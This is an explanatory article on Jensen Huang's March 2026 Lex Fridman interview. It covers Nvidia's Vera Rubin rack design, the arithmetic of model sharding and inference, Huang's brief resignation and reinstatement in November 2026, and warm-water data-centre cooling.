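# Jensen Huang on AI factories and infrastructure in the March 2026 Lex Fridman interview

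## The interview and the terms needed to follow it

On 23 March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman published a conversation of nearly two and a half hours with Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia. Nvidia is the American company that dominates the market for chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the conversation concerned infrastructure: the chips, the cabinets that hold them, the electricity they draw, the companies that supply the parts, and how much of it the world will buy. Huang's central claim was that the purpose of computers has changed from storing files and fetching them on request to generating something new each time. He calls the buildings that house these computers "AI factories".

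Huang, a native of Taiwan, started Nvidia in 1993 with two other engineers to improve computer graphics for video games and multimedia, according to Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang shaped Nvidia's journey* (2026). Games are now a small part of the business. Data centres brought in about 93 percent of the company's $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. It also designs the networks that join the chips, the software that runs on them and the cabinets that hold them. Other companies build these designs into their own products or rent out the computing as a cloud service.

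Fridman is a computer scientist who hosts a podcast of long interviews, and this was episode 494. It came a week after Huang's keynote at GTC, Nvidia's yearly conference, and they talk as if the audience had watched the keynote. They mention Vera Rubin, the generation of machines Nvidia was then promoting, with little introduction.

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* begins with what Nvidia calls extreme co-design, the practice of designing chips, networks, software, power and cooling together. Huang then told the story of CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and discussed the "scaling laws" by which more computing yields more capable AI. He considered whether electricity, the supply of parts or memory chips might limit that scaling. The conversation moved on to a proposal for using spare capacity on the electricity grid, Elon Musk's quickly built Colossus data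 centre in Memphis, Huang's method of engineering, China's technology industry, and TSMC. Fridman then asked about Nvidia's protection against competitors, data centres in orbit, and whether the company might one day be worth $10 trillion. Huang answered the last question with the factory argument, and added that $3 trillion in revenue was possible "in the near future". The remaining fifty minutes covered leadership, video games, jobs, consciousness and death, and included the remark that drew the headlines, "I think we've achieved AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Huang was referring to a definition Fridman had just proposed, an AI able to start and run a company worth more than a billion dollars.

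Fridman is an open admirer. He introduced Nvidia as one of the most important companies in the history of civilisation, and near the end he spoke "from a fan perspective". His engineering questions are often good, but he rarely challenges an answer. He did ask more than once about bottlenecks at Nvidia's suppliers. Huang replied that he did not worry, because he had told the suppliers what he needed and believed what they told him. Fridman said this was great to hear and moved on to electricity.

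Huang was describing products he sells, and he was open about using his keynotes to shape the "belief system" of Nvidia's partners and employees. He also told Fridman that he visits suppliers, explains the demand he foresees and asks them to invest several billion dollars each. His forecasts of enormous demand are therefore partly a way to get suppliers to build the capacity Nvidia needs to grow. They are still useful, because Huang deals with nearly every large buyer of AI chips and probably sees their plans earlier than most outsiders do. He also said that he is "fairly certain" of most of what he says in public, since other people act on it. But his numbers should still be checked against a source with less at stake, which Fridman did not do in the interview.

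### From a typed question to an answer

When someone types "What can I cook with eggs, rice and spinach?" into a chatbot on a phone, the phone does almost none of the computing. It sends the question to a data centre, a building full of computers with the power supply and cooling they need. Software there splits the question into about a dozen tokens, the units of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads and produces. The software then turns each token into a list of numbers.

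The model also consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The computer hides the next token in a piece of text, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Nemotron 3 Super, a model that Nvidia gives away, has 120 billion parameters, and Huang talked about models with 4 trillion or 10 trillion. Once training ends, the parameters normally stay the same. Running the finished model to get output is called inference, and answering the question about dinner is an example.

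To produce an answer, the computer combines the numbers for the question with the model's parameters in a very long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. "You" might get a high probability as the first word of the reply, and "carburettor" one close to zero. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again to get the next one. A 300-token reply takes roughly 300 rounds, each needing the result of the one before. The data centre sends the tokens back as they appear, so a chatbot's answer arrives piece by piece.

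Within a single round, though, most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does a few at a time. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, can do thousands at once. Engineers developed it for video games, where a computer can work out the colour of each point on the screen separately, and it turned out to suit AI as well.

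The largest models do not fit in the memory of one GPU. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model with 4 trillion parameters needs 4 terabytes, many times what a single GPU holds. The work is therefore spread over a rack, which is a cabinet of computing equipment. In the Vera Rubin rack, 72 GPUs work as one machine.

If the same person asks the software to plan a week of dinners and order the missing ingredients, one reply isn't enough. The job needs an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools along the way. The agent might search for recipes, check a calendar and fill a basket on a grocer's website, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. Each step requires more inference, and an agent can also start other agents to do parts of the job. One typed sentence can lead to many thousands of tokens, most of which the user never sees. This is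 a large part of why Huang expects demand for computing to keep rising.

All of this takes electricity, which is measured in two units that are easy to confuse. Watts measure how fast a machine uses energy, and watt-hours measure how much it has used. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. The largest data centres now draw power on the scale of a gigawatt (a billion watts), as much as half a million of those kettles running at once. At one gigawatt, a data centre uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. The power available at a site limits how many machines an operator can run there, and the energy they use accounts for most of the electricity bill.

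Huang's favourite measure of a computer is tokens per second per watt. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so the seconds cancel out and the measure is equivalent to tokens per joule. A machine that produced exactly one token per joule, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, would use 300 joules for the 300-token answer about dinner. That is a twelfth of a watt-hour, which the kettle uses in about a seventh of a second. A data centre that could give a full gigawatt to such machines would produce a billion tokens per second. At two tokens per joule, it would produce two billion from the same power supply, giving its owner twice as much to sell.

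### Errors in the transcript

Human transcribers produced the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, which begins with a warning that it may contain mistakes. It does contain some, and a few of them change the meaning.

The transcript twice gets the name Groq wrong. Groq designs inference chips, and its technology went into one of Nvidia's new racks. The name is written as "Grok" when Huang talks about a product that Nvidia has "just announced", and ten minutes later the new rack appears as "Rock". Grok, with a k, is the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and Musk comes up later in the conversation, so a reader could easily think the first passage is about a deal with him.

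In the exchange about AGI, "Open-Claude" should read OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent program that was very popular in early 2026, and Huang called it "the iPhone of tokens". The same passage mentions "a Claude" building a web service and people in China sending "their Claudes" to look for work. Huang probably said "claw" and "claws", which he uses elsewhere in the conversation for agents of this type. Claude is a model made by the AI company Anthropic, so the printed version makes his prediction appear to be about the wrong product.

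The transcript also has Fridman describing a single rack as containing "4,000 pods". Nvidia uses "pod" to mean a group of 40 racks, so a rack can't contain pods. He must have meant 4,000 pounds, or two US tons, since Huang had said 15 minutes earlier that racks ship at "two, three tons" each.

Times in the transcript are about six minutes earlier than those in the chapter list on the episode's page, Lex Fridman Podcast *#494*, because the chapter list counts the advertisements at the start. This difference matters when checking a quotation against the recording.

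### Huang's resignation and return

Huang was Nvidia's chief executive when Fridman interviewed him and is now, but he was out of the post for eleven days in November 2026. Articles from those days name Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, as interim chief executive. Xinhua correctly described her that way on 18 November.

In Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang wrote, "I was unfaithful to my wife." On 8 November the board opened an independent investigation because of reports that he had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to Nvidia's statement. On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director. According to *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026), the New York Times had reported an affair between Huang and an employee who reported to him the day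 before the announcement, following news of a separate affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products. Jensen Huang had not publicly named an immediate successor. In March he had told Fridman that he didn't believe in succession planning and hoped to die on the job.

On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, only days after turning down his offer to come back. According to Nvidia's announcement, the board was satisfied about his candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, was confident that his return posed no risk to national security. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reported that President Donald Trump had called for the reinstatement and took credit for it. Kress went back to being chief financial officer alone.

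The more serious allegations remain unproven. Scribner wrote that the US government had accused Alice Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset, but Huamani and Madhani report that the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy. The department is conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang denied sharing confidential information with her (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). During twelve hours of questioning by members of two House committees on 1 December, he said that he did not believe she was a spy, that Nvidia had complied with the export rules, and that it had not knowingly diverted chips to China. He also answered many questions by saying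 he didn't know or didn't recall. The chairmen of both committees were dissatisfied, and one, John Moolenaar, said Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit" (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). The board has said it will complete its own investigation.

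## The Vera Rubin rack: 72 processors built as one computer

Nvidia's main example of extreme co-design is the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Fridman first asked what makes it so hard to design so many parts together. Huang began with why Nvidia has to do it. "The problem no longer fits inside one computer," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript.

He meant the problem of training or running a very large AI model, which would take too long on one GPU even if the model fitted in its memory. But once a company spreads the work over many machines, Huang said, "everything gets in the way". The GPUs have to exchange results over a network, and the switches take time to direct this traffic. The CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, also take time to prepare work for the GPUs.

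### Amdahl's law and the million-fold speedup

Huang called this "the Amdahl's law problem", after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. The law gives the speedup of a whole job when someone speeds up only part of it:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original running time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. In Huang's example, computation is half of the job (p = 0.5) and becomes a million times faster (s = 1,000,000). The term p/s is then almost zero, so the speedup is about 1/0.5, or 2, and a ten-hour job still takes about five hours.

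Even if 99 percent of a job becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole job becomes only about 91 times faster (1/(0.01 + 0.00099)). The unchanged one percent then takes up most of the running time, and no improvement to the other 99 percent could push the total speedup past 100.

In AI, much of the part that faster processors leave untouched is communication. Suppose a group of GPUs spends ten seconds calculating and one second exchanging results. GPUs that are ten times as fast cut the total from eleven seconds to two, a speedup of 5.5, and communication now takes half of the time. Another tenfold improvement in the GPUs alone would not even double the speed. If Nvidia made only GPUs, its customers would get less out of each new one, which is a good reason for it to work on networks and switches too. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in this argument because it would like to sell all of these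 parts, but the arithmetic is the same whoever makes them.

Huang's stated aim goes further. Someone who adds 10,000 computers, he said, would like the work "to go a million times faster". Parallelism alone can't do that. If the work divides perfectly, 10,000 identical computers finish it 10,000 times sooner, and by Amdahl's law that is the ceiling. Even a 5,000-fold speedup is possible only if no more than about one part in 10,000 of the job resists division. (Computers sometimes beat the ceiling a little, because a smaller share of the data fits into each machine's fastest memory.)

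The other factor of 100 has to come from faster computers or from less work. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, for example, means a chip moves a quarter as much data and can do roughly four times as many calculations in the same time. If better chips then gave a factor of five and better algorithms another five, the three gains would multiply to 100. These figures are only illustrative, as was Huang's million, but he was right that buying more machines would not be enough to reach it.

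Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. AI companies often add machines to serve more people, and two copies of a chatbot answering different users hardly need to communicate. The law matters most when a company wants a single training run or a single answer to finish sooner.

### How engineers split a model across GPUs

Huang listed three things to split, or "shard": the data, the model and the pipeline. Large systems usually combine all of them.

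Splitting the data is the simplest method. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. During training, the copies must combine their parameter adjustments after each step to stay identical. During inference, each copy serves different users. This works only if a complete copy fits in the memory of the GPU or group.

A model consists of many layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Engineers split the model itself by dividing the multiplications inside each layer among the GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs combine the parts before the next layer starts. In a model with 100 layers, a 300-token answer requires at least 30,000 of these exchanges, one after another. Even short delays add up, so the links between GPUs must be very fast.

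A pipeline works like an assembly line. One group of GPUs holds the first layers, another group holds the next ones, and each passes its results along. This creates much less traffic than splitting every layer. But a token still has to go through every stage in turn, so a pipeline lets a system serve more people without making any one answer arrive sooner. GPUs also sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

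Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. Many of their layers contain a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces calculation, since a model with 10 trillion parameters might use only a few hundred billion on any one token. But all the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

Suppose each of these layers has 288 experts. Eight GPUs would have to hold 36 experts each, while 72 GPUs would hold four each. At each of these layers, the GPUs send every token's data to the GPUs that hold its experts and then collect the results, so any GPU may need to reach any other. Before Grace Blackwell, the generation that preceded Vera Rubin, Nvidia's standard server joined eight GPUs by NVLink, its fast connection between GPUs. Data for an expert outside that group had to cross the ordinary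 data-centre network, which in the Vera Rubin rack carries about a seventh as much data per second as NVLink. Huang told Fridman that Nvidia went from 8 linked GPUs to 72 because of mixture-of-experts models.

According to Nvidia's description of the pod, the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine trays of NVLink switches. About 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, connect the trays at the back so that every GPU can reach every other one through the switches. Nvidia packs the GPUs tightly because copper can carry such fast signals only a short distance.

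Nvidia's description of the result as "one giant GPU" is a slight overstatement. A Rubin GPU reads its own memory at up to 19.2 terabytes per second, but NVLink connects it to the rest of the rack at no more than 3 terabytes per second. Engineers still have to decide which part of a model goes on which GPU, though with NVLink a poor choice hurts performance far less than it would across an ordinary network.

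### Whether a 10-trillion-parameter model fits

Huang also said that with 72 linked GPUs, Nvidia could put an entire model of 4 trillion or 10 trillion parameters "in one computing domain". At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips beside the processor. Eight GPUs hold 2.3 terabytes, less than half the model's size, and 72 hold 20.7 terabytes.

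The spare 15 terabytes leave room for the KV cache, where "KV" stands for "keys and values". The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far in a conversation, because calculating them all again for each new token would be very slow. It shares the memory with the parameters, and it grows with the length of each conversation and the number of people using the model.

Huang was actually speaking about the Grace Blackwell rack, whose original version has less memory, about 186 gigabytes per GPU or 13.4 terabytes in all. A 10-trillion-parameter model still fits at 4 bits. At 8 bits it takes 10 terabytes and leaves rather little room for the KV cache, and at 16 bits it doesn't fit, so the claim depends on the 4-bit format. In Nvidia's transcript of his GTC keynote (2026), Huang says the company has shown that its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, works for inference without loss of precision.

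Training a model takes more memory than running it. Common training methods store several extra numbers for each parameter, bringing the total to around 16 bytes per parameter. A 10-trillion-parameter model would then need 160 terabytes, the memory of about eight Vera Rubin racks. Huang's claim holds for running such a model, which seems to be what he meant.

### Five kinds of rack for agents

Huang described the Grace Blackwell rack as a machine for running language models and Vera Rubin as a machine for running agents. An agent spends much of its time on things other than generating text, so Nvidia designed five kinds of rack that work together in a pod.

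The model that chooses each step for the agent planning a week of dinners runs on the NVL72 racks. When the agent opens a grocer's website or runs a short program to compare prices, it uses ordinary software, which runs better on CPUs than on GPUs. Nvidia offers a rack of up to 256 Vera CPUs for this work. Each job runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a mistake can't damage anything else. The agent can't take its next step until the tool has finished, so slow CPUs would delay it however fast the GPUs were.

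Nvidia advertises more than 22,500 sandboxes per rack. Each Vera CPU has 88 cores, which each run their own stream of instructions, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). With 256 CPUs, that makes 22,528 cores, so Nvidia appears to be counting one sandbox per core. The figure gives little indication of how demanding a job each sandbox could handle.

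A long job also builds up a large KV cache. While the agent waits for the grocer's website, its cache takes up GPU memory that other users could use. The system can move the cache to the BlueField-4 STX storage rack and fetch it back later, which is quicker than having the model reprocess the whole conversation. Several agents working on the same documents can also share one cache. The Spectrum-6 SPX racks contain the network switches that connect all the other racks. Some of these switches save power by turning electrical signals into light right beside the switch chip instead of in separate plug-in modules.

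The remaining kind, the Groq 3 LPX rack, generates tokens quickly. It contains 256 chips that Nvidia calls language processing units, or LPUs.

The pod's 40 racks contain 1,152 Rubin GPUs, so 16 of the racks are NVL72s. Nvidia says the pod has 1.2 quadrillion transistors and nearly 20,000 dies, the separate pieces of silicon that go into chips. It puts the pod's speed at 60 exaflops, or 60 billion billion calculations per second. Huang's keynote gives 3.6 exaflops for one NVL72, so the 16 NVL72s account for almost all of the pod's speed. These calculations use 4-bit numbers, so the figures aren't comparable with the exaflops of scientific supercomputers, which use 64-bit numbers.

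### What the Groq chips do

A model answers in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPUs can process them together and do many calculations with each parameter they fetch from memory. In the second, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. The GPUs have to fetch the parameters again at each step and do far fewer calculations with them, so memory speed usually limits how fast the model generates the answer.

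The GPU memory in a Vera Rubin rack delivers a combined 1,400 terabytes per second, which limits how fast the rack can generate tokens. When many people use a 5-terabyte model at once, their tokens together need nearly all of its experts, so the rack has to read almost the whole model for each round of tokens. It can do this at most 280 times a second, which gives each person no more than about 280 tokens per second unless the software uses techniques such as guessing several tokens ahead. Smaller models run faster, but Huang said in his keynote that an NVL72 "runs out of steam" if a customer wants 1,000 tokens per second instead of 400.

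Groq's chips avoid much of this delay because their memory is on the chip itself, where it is far quicker to read. Their software also works out in advance exactly when each piece of data will arrive, so the chip spends no time on scheduling. But this type of memory takes up a lot of silicon. One Groq chip holds 500 megabytes, and a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as a single Rubin GPU. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill nearly eight racks. Huang acknowledged that this limited capacity had kept Groq from reaching the mainstream.

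Nvidia's solution divides the work within each layer. A layer usually has an attention part, which uses the KV cache to relate the current token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which passes the token through large blocks of parameters (the experts, in a mixture-of-experts model). The Rubin GPUs read the prompt and do the attention part, since they have room for the cache, and the Groq chips do the feed-forward part. The two kinds of chip must therefore exchange data at every layer for every token. Huang said they do this over Ethernet, the standard type of network, in a special mode that cuts the delay by about half. The design gets around a limit in memory speed by relying more on the network, which raises Amdahl's problem again.

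Huang said Nvidia had licensed the technology for these chips from Groq and "acquired the team" that worked on it. Samsung makes the chips, and in March he expected to ship them in about the third quarter. He said customers who mostly want to produce as many tokens as possible should buy only Vera Rubin, while those with a lot of coding and other valuable, urgent work might add Groq to about a quarter of their data centre.

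### How Huang organises the design work

Huang thinks a company's structure should reflect what it makes, and he complained to Fridman that the organisation charts of burger, software and car companies all look alike. More than 60 people report directly to him, almost all with engineering backgrounds, including specialists in memory, CPUs, GPUs and optics. He doesn't meet them one to one. Someone presents a problem and the whole group works on it, so an expert on power can object to a cooling proposal before anyone builds it. People may stop listening when a subject doesn't concern them, but Huang said he will call them out if they miss something they could have helped with.

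This makes sense for a product whose parts depend so heavily on one another. But an hour's meeting takes 60 hours of senior people's time, and some of them may hesitate to admit a problem in front of so many colleagues. Huang didn't discuss these drawbacks, and Fridman didn't ask about them.

His other main tool is a test he calls the "speed of light", meaning "the limit of what physics can do". Before starting a design, his engineers work out the best possible value for each measure separately: memory speed, power, cost, manufacturing time, even the number of people. They make compromises between these measures only afterwards. The ceiling of 280 tokens per second is a calculation of this kind. A team that measured 140 would know it was losing half of the possible speed and could look for the cause.

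Huang dislikes starting from the current figure and improving it. If a process takes 74 days and someone offers to do it in 72, he asks why it takes 74 and how long it would take if they built it from nothing. The answer might be six. There may be good reasons for the other 68 days, such as saving money, but now everyone knows what they are. The six days is an engineer's estimate rather than a limit of physics, as are most "limits" on cost or staff, but people still have to justify the gap. The new rack's compute trays fit this approach. Nvidia removed their cables, hoses and fans, and says that assembling a tray now takes five minutes, compared with nearly two hours before.

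Huang said new AI model designs appear about every six months, while new hardware designs take about three years, so Nvidia has to guess what future models will need. It builds its own models, talks to nearly every AI company and tries to keep its chips flexible. Its guess about mixture-of-experts models turned out well. If a future type of model needed much less traffic between GPUs, customers would benefit less from the rack's cables and switches.

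### Delivery, slower links and the next rack

Vera Rubin shipped on time. In March Nvidia said it was on track for the second half of 2026. Mujtaba (2026) reported in *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* that the first racks reached large cloud companies in June. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported that commercial shipments had begun by late August, when the company forecast $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales for the quarter. Nvidia reached that figure, Shilov (2026) reported in November in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia's results announcement of 17 November lists the NVL72 as shipped, but that doesn't show that customers also had the Groq racks.

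The racks were slower in two respects than Nvidia had first promised. Amir (2026) wrote in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that the company had "quietly edited" the specifications. The figures below come from PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

| Vera Rubin NVL72, whole rack | Originally announced | Final |
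|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory speed | 1,580 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| NVLink speed | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Ordinary network speed | 28.8 TB/s | 32.4 TB/s |

Nvidia did not change its figures for compute speed. But memory speed limits how fast the rack generates tokens, and NVLink carries the traffic between experts, so the cuts affect the jobs Nvidia built the rack to do. At the original memory speed, the ceiling for the 5-terabyte model would have been 316 tokens per second instead of 280. The memory of the smaller system, which has eight Rubin GPUs, also fell from 2.3 terabytes to 2. A 4-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits would now fill that memory and leave no room for a KV cache.

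Reliability is a concern with so many parts in one machine. If every GPU had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week (an illustrative figure), a group of eight would have a 0.8 percent chance of at least one failure, and a group of 72 would have about a 7 percent chance. When a model is spread over the whole rack, one failed GPU can interrupt all of it. Huang acknowledged in his keynote that early testing of Grace Blackwell with customers "was really complicated" because of the move to 72, and said that Vera Rubin was going much better. Nvidia says operators can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, that the rack still works with several of these trays missing, and that the GPUs constantly check themselves for faults. These features should help with maintenance and broken switches, but when a GPU fails, the software still has to reload that GPU's part of the model elsewhere.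 Nvidia's description doesn't include failure rates, which buyers would need to judge how well the features work.

Buyers also become more dependent on one supplier, since the GPUs, the CPUs, NVLink and most of the network all come from Nvidia. Nvidia responds that the design is open. It has given its rack design to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares hardware designs, and more than 80 partners supply parts or build systems. One version of the rack can hold other companies' AI chips. Customers can choose who builds the cabinet, but if they want 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, they still have to use Nvidia's GPUs and switches.

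The most specific outside criticism concerns the next rack, Kyber, which is meant to link 144 GPUs. Copper cables can't reach far enough to connect that many, so Kyber uses a midplane instead, a large circuit board with GPUs plugged into one side and switches into the other. In July 2026 the analyst firm SemiAnalysis said that problems making this board had delayed Kyber to 2028, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap after customers objected (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). It is hard for Nvidia to dismiss SemiAnalysis as hostile, because Huang proudly showed the firm's test results in his March keynote.

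Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Huang rejected the reports in Tokyo a few days later (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*). But he promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin and did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). He was right about Vera Rubin, but Kyber isn't due until 2027, so that dispute remains open. Nvidia has another way to go beyond 72 GPUs. In March it also announced a system that joins eight 72-GPU racks with optical links, for 576 GPUs in all, and said it had a working prototype built from Grace Blackwell parts.

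## Cooling: warm water in data centres, radiators in orbit

A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, so a Vera Rubin rack gives off a lot of it. Electricity used to remove that heat can't be used to produce tokens. Huang said little about cooling in the interview. He named it as one of the things Nvidia designs together with its chips, and returned to it briefly when Fridman asked about data centres in orbit. The detail here comes from his keynotes and Nvidia's technical documents.

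In January 2026, Huang said at CES, a technology fair in Las Vegas, that water can enter the Vera Rubin rack at 45°C and that at this temperature "no water chillers are necessary for data centers", as Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reported. Chillers are large refrigeration machines. His remarks pushed down shares in cooling companies the next day. Johnson Controls, which makes chillers, fell 6.2 percent, and Modine fell 7.5 percent after an earlier drop of as much as 21 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO's CES Talk* (2026).

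### From the chip to the outside air

*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts the maximum power of one Rubin GPU at 2,300 watts. Its heat passes through a metal lid and a thin layer of liquid metal into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels for coolant. Nvidia has reduced the spacing of the channels from 0.15 to 0.1 millimetres so that more metal touches the coolant. A layer of gold stops the liquid metal from corroding the copper.

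The coolant is three parts water to one part propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The chip runs hotter than that, so heat still flows into the liquid.

Pipes then take the coolant to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. Thin metal walls in the exchanger let heat pass from the coolant to the building's water without the liquids mixing, which keeps dirt out of the tiny channels. The building's water arrives at 41°C, takes up the heat and flows outdoors to a dry cooler, a large radiator with fans, much like the one in a car, that passes the heat to the outside air.

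A simple formula gives the amount of coolant a rack needs:

heat per second = mass of coolant per second × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. For water it is about 4.18 kilojoules.

Nvidia gives two figures for the rack's power. Its overview of MaxLPS, a system for managing power in data centres, uses 227 kilowatts for a rack at its highest setting, which is close to the 180 to 220 kilowatts that Chu and colleagues estimated. But Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, from August 2026, lists 330 kilowatts. Three of the rack's four power shelves can together supply exactly that much, so the higher figure may describe electrical capacity rather than heat. The example campus in the same design also has only 240 megawatts for 1,536 GPU racks and their cooling, or 156 kilowatts per rack. For sizing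 the coolant flow, 227 kilowatts therefore seems the better figure.

If the water warms by ten degrees, the rack needs 227 / (4.18 × 10), or about 5.4 kilograms of water per second, which is roughly 330 litres per minute. The glycol mixture holds a little less heat than pure water, so it needs slightly more flow. Nvidia's design calls for at least 1.5 litres per minute for each kilowatt, or 340 litres per minute, enough to fill a bathtub in about half a minute. The same coolant circulates in the loop for years, so the rack doesn't consume it.

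Air cooling would be impractical at this power. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so fans would have to push nearly 19 cubic metres of air through the rack every second.

The drawback of warm coolant is that more of it must flow through the rack. Chu and colleagues expect the liquid to leave the rack at no more than about 65°C, so the warmer it enters, the less it can heat up. Halving the temperature rise doubles the flow needed. They expected Vera Rubin to need 2 to 2.5 times the flow of the previous generation, partly for this reason and partly because the rack produces about twice the heat. The higher flow requires larger pumps and connectors, and each distribution unit can serve fewer racks. A 2-megawatt unit can serve only eight racks at 227 kilowatts each.

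### Why warm water can replace chillers

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. On a 30°C day, a radiator and fans can cool water to 41°C. If the computers needed water at 20°C, the outside air would warm it, so the operator would need a chiller. A chiller uses a compressor to force heat from the cold water into the warmer air, as a refrigerator does, and compressors use a lot of electricity. Nvidia quotes an industry estimate that running a chiller plant one degree warmer saves about 4 percent of the energy used for cooling.

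Huang's announcement surprised investors more than engineers. Blackwell racks could already use cooling water above 40°C, Chu and colleagues wrote, and Lenovo and HPE had been promoting 45°C systems since early 2025. IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60°C coolant about 16 years ago, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?*. Yet most operators of Blackwell machines were designing for water at 20 to 30°C in February 2026.

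Vera Rubin removes one reason for doing so. In Blackwell's compute trays, liquid removed about 85 percent of the heat and fans blew air over the remaining parts, so the room needed cool air. The new trays have cold plates on everything and no fans, so warm summer air in the room does not harm them.

Nvidia says in its description of the pod that using coolant at 45°C instead of 35°C can free enough power for up to 10 percent more Vera Rubin racks. This is possible at some sites. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts and uses 16 for cooling and other overheads, leaving 84 for computers. Ten percent more computers would need 92.4 megawatts, so the overheads would have to fall to 7.6 megawatts. A site that runs chillers for much of the year might manage that. If the overheads were only 8 megawatts to begin with, even eliminating them would make room for less than 9 percent more racks. The claim is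 therefore most plausible for sites that cool inefficiently now but have a climate that allows efficient cooling.

Nvidia also advertises that the same power supply can run 30 or even 40 percent more GPUs. Those figures include savings from running GPUs below their maximum power and from moving unused power between racks, so warm water accounts for only part of the gain.

### Hot places, old buildings and water

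Nvidia's documents are more cautious than Huang was at CES. The August reference design still includes two utility buildings with chillers. It also has a second, cooler water loop for air conditioning, because some other equipment and the people in the building need cool air.

Nvidia is less clear about how often the chillers would run. Ali Heydari, its director of data centre cooling, says in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that some climates might need them for "maybe 1% of the year". The MaxLPS overview says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year, including chillers in the hottest conditions. The overview is more specific, and operators would be wise to plan around it.

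The difficulty is that on hot days the air is only slightly cooler than the water. At 35°C, the air is six degrees cooler than the water going back to the racks. At 38°C the gap is only three degrees, and the dry cooler needs far more surface and airflow to remove the same heat. Above 41°C it can't cool the water to the required temperature. CoolIT Systems (2026), which has a commercial interest in promoting liquid cooling, warns that hot and humid regions still need chillers and that heat waves above 35°C make cooling with outside air less effective even in moderate climates.

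Das modelled a 10-megawatt data centre in twelve American locations and found that dry cooling was not feasible in Phoenix, Las Vegas or Tucson at the temperatures engineers normally design for. Those cities exceed these temperatures for only 0.4 percent of the year, or about 35 hours. An operator could slow the computers down during those hours, which would also help the electricity grid on a hot afternoon. Otherwise it has to buy chillers or evaporate water.

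Chu and colleagues estimate that chillers cost about $0.5 million per megawatt and dry coolers about $0.2 million, so a one-gigawatt site that never needs chillers would save around $300 million on equipment. A site that needs chillers for a few days a year still has to buy them, which removes much of that saving, but it saves most of the electricity they would have used.

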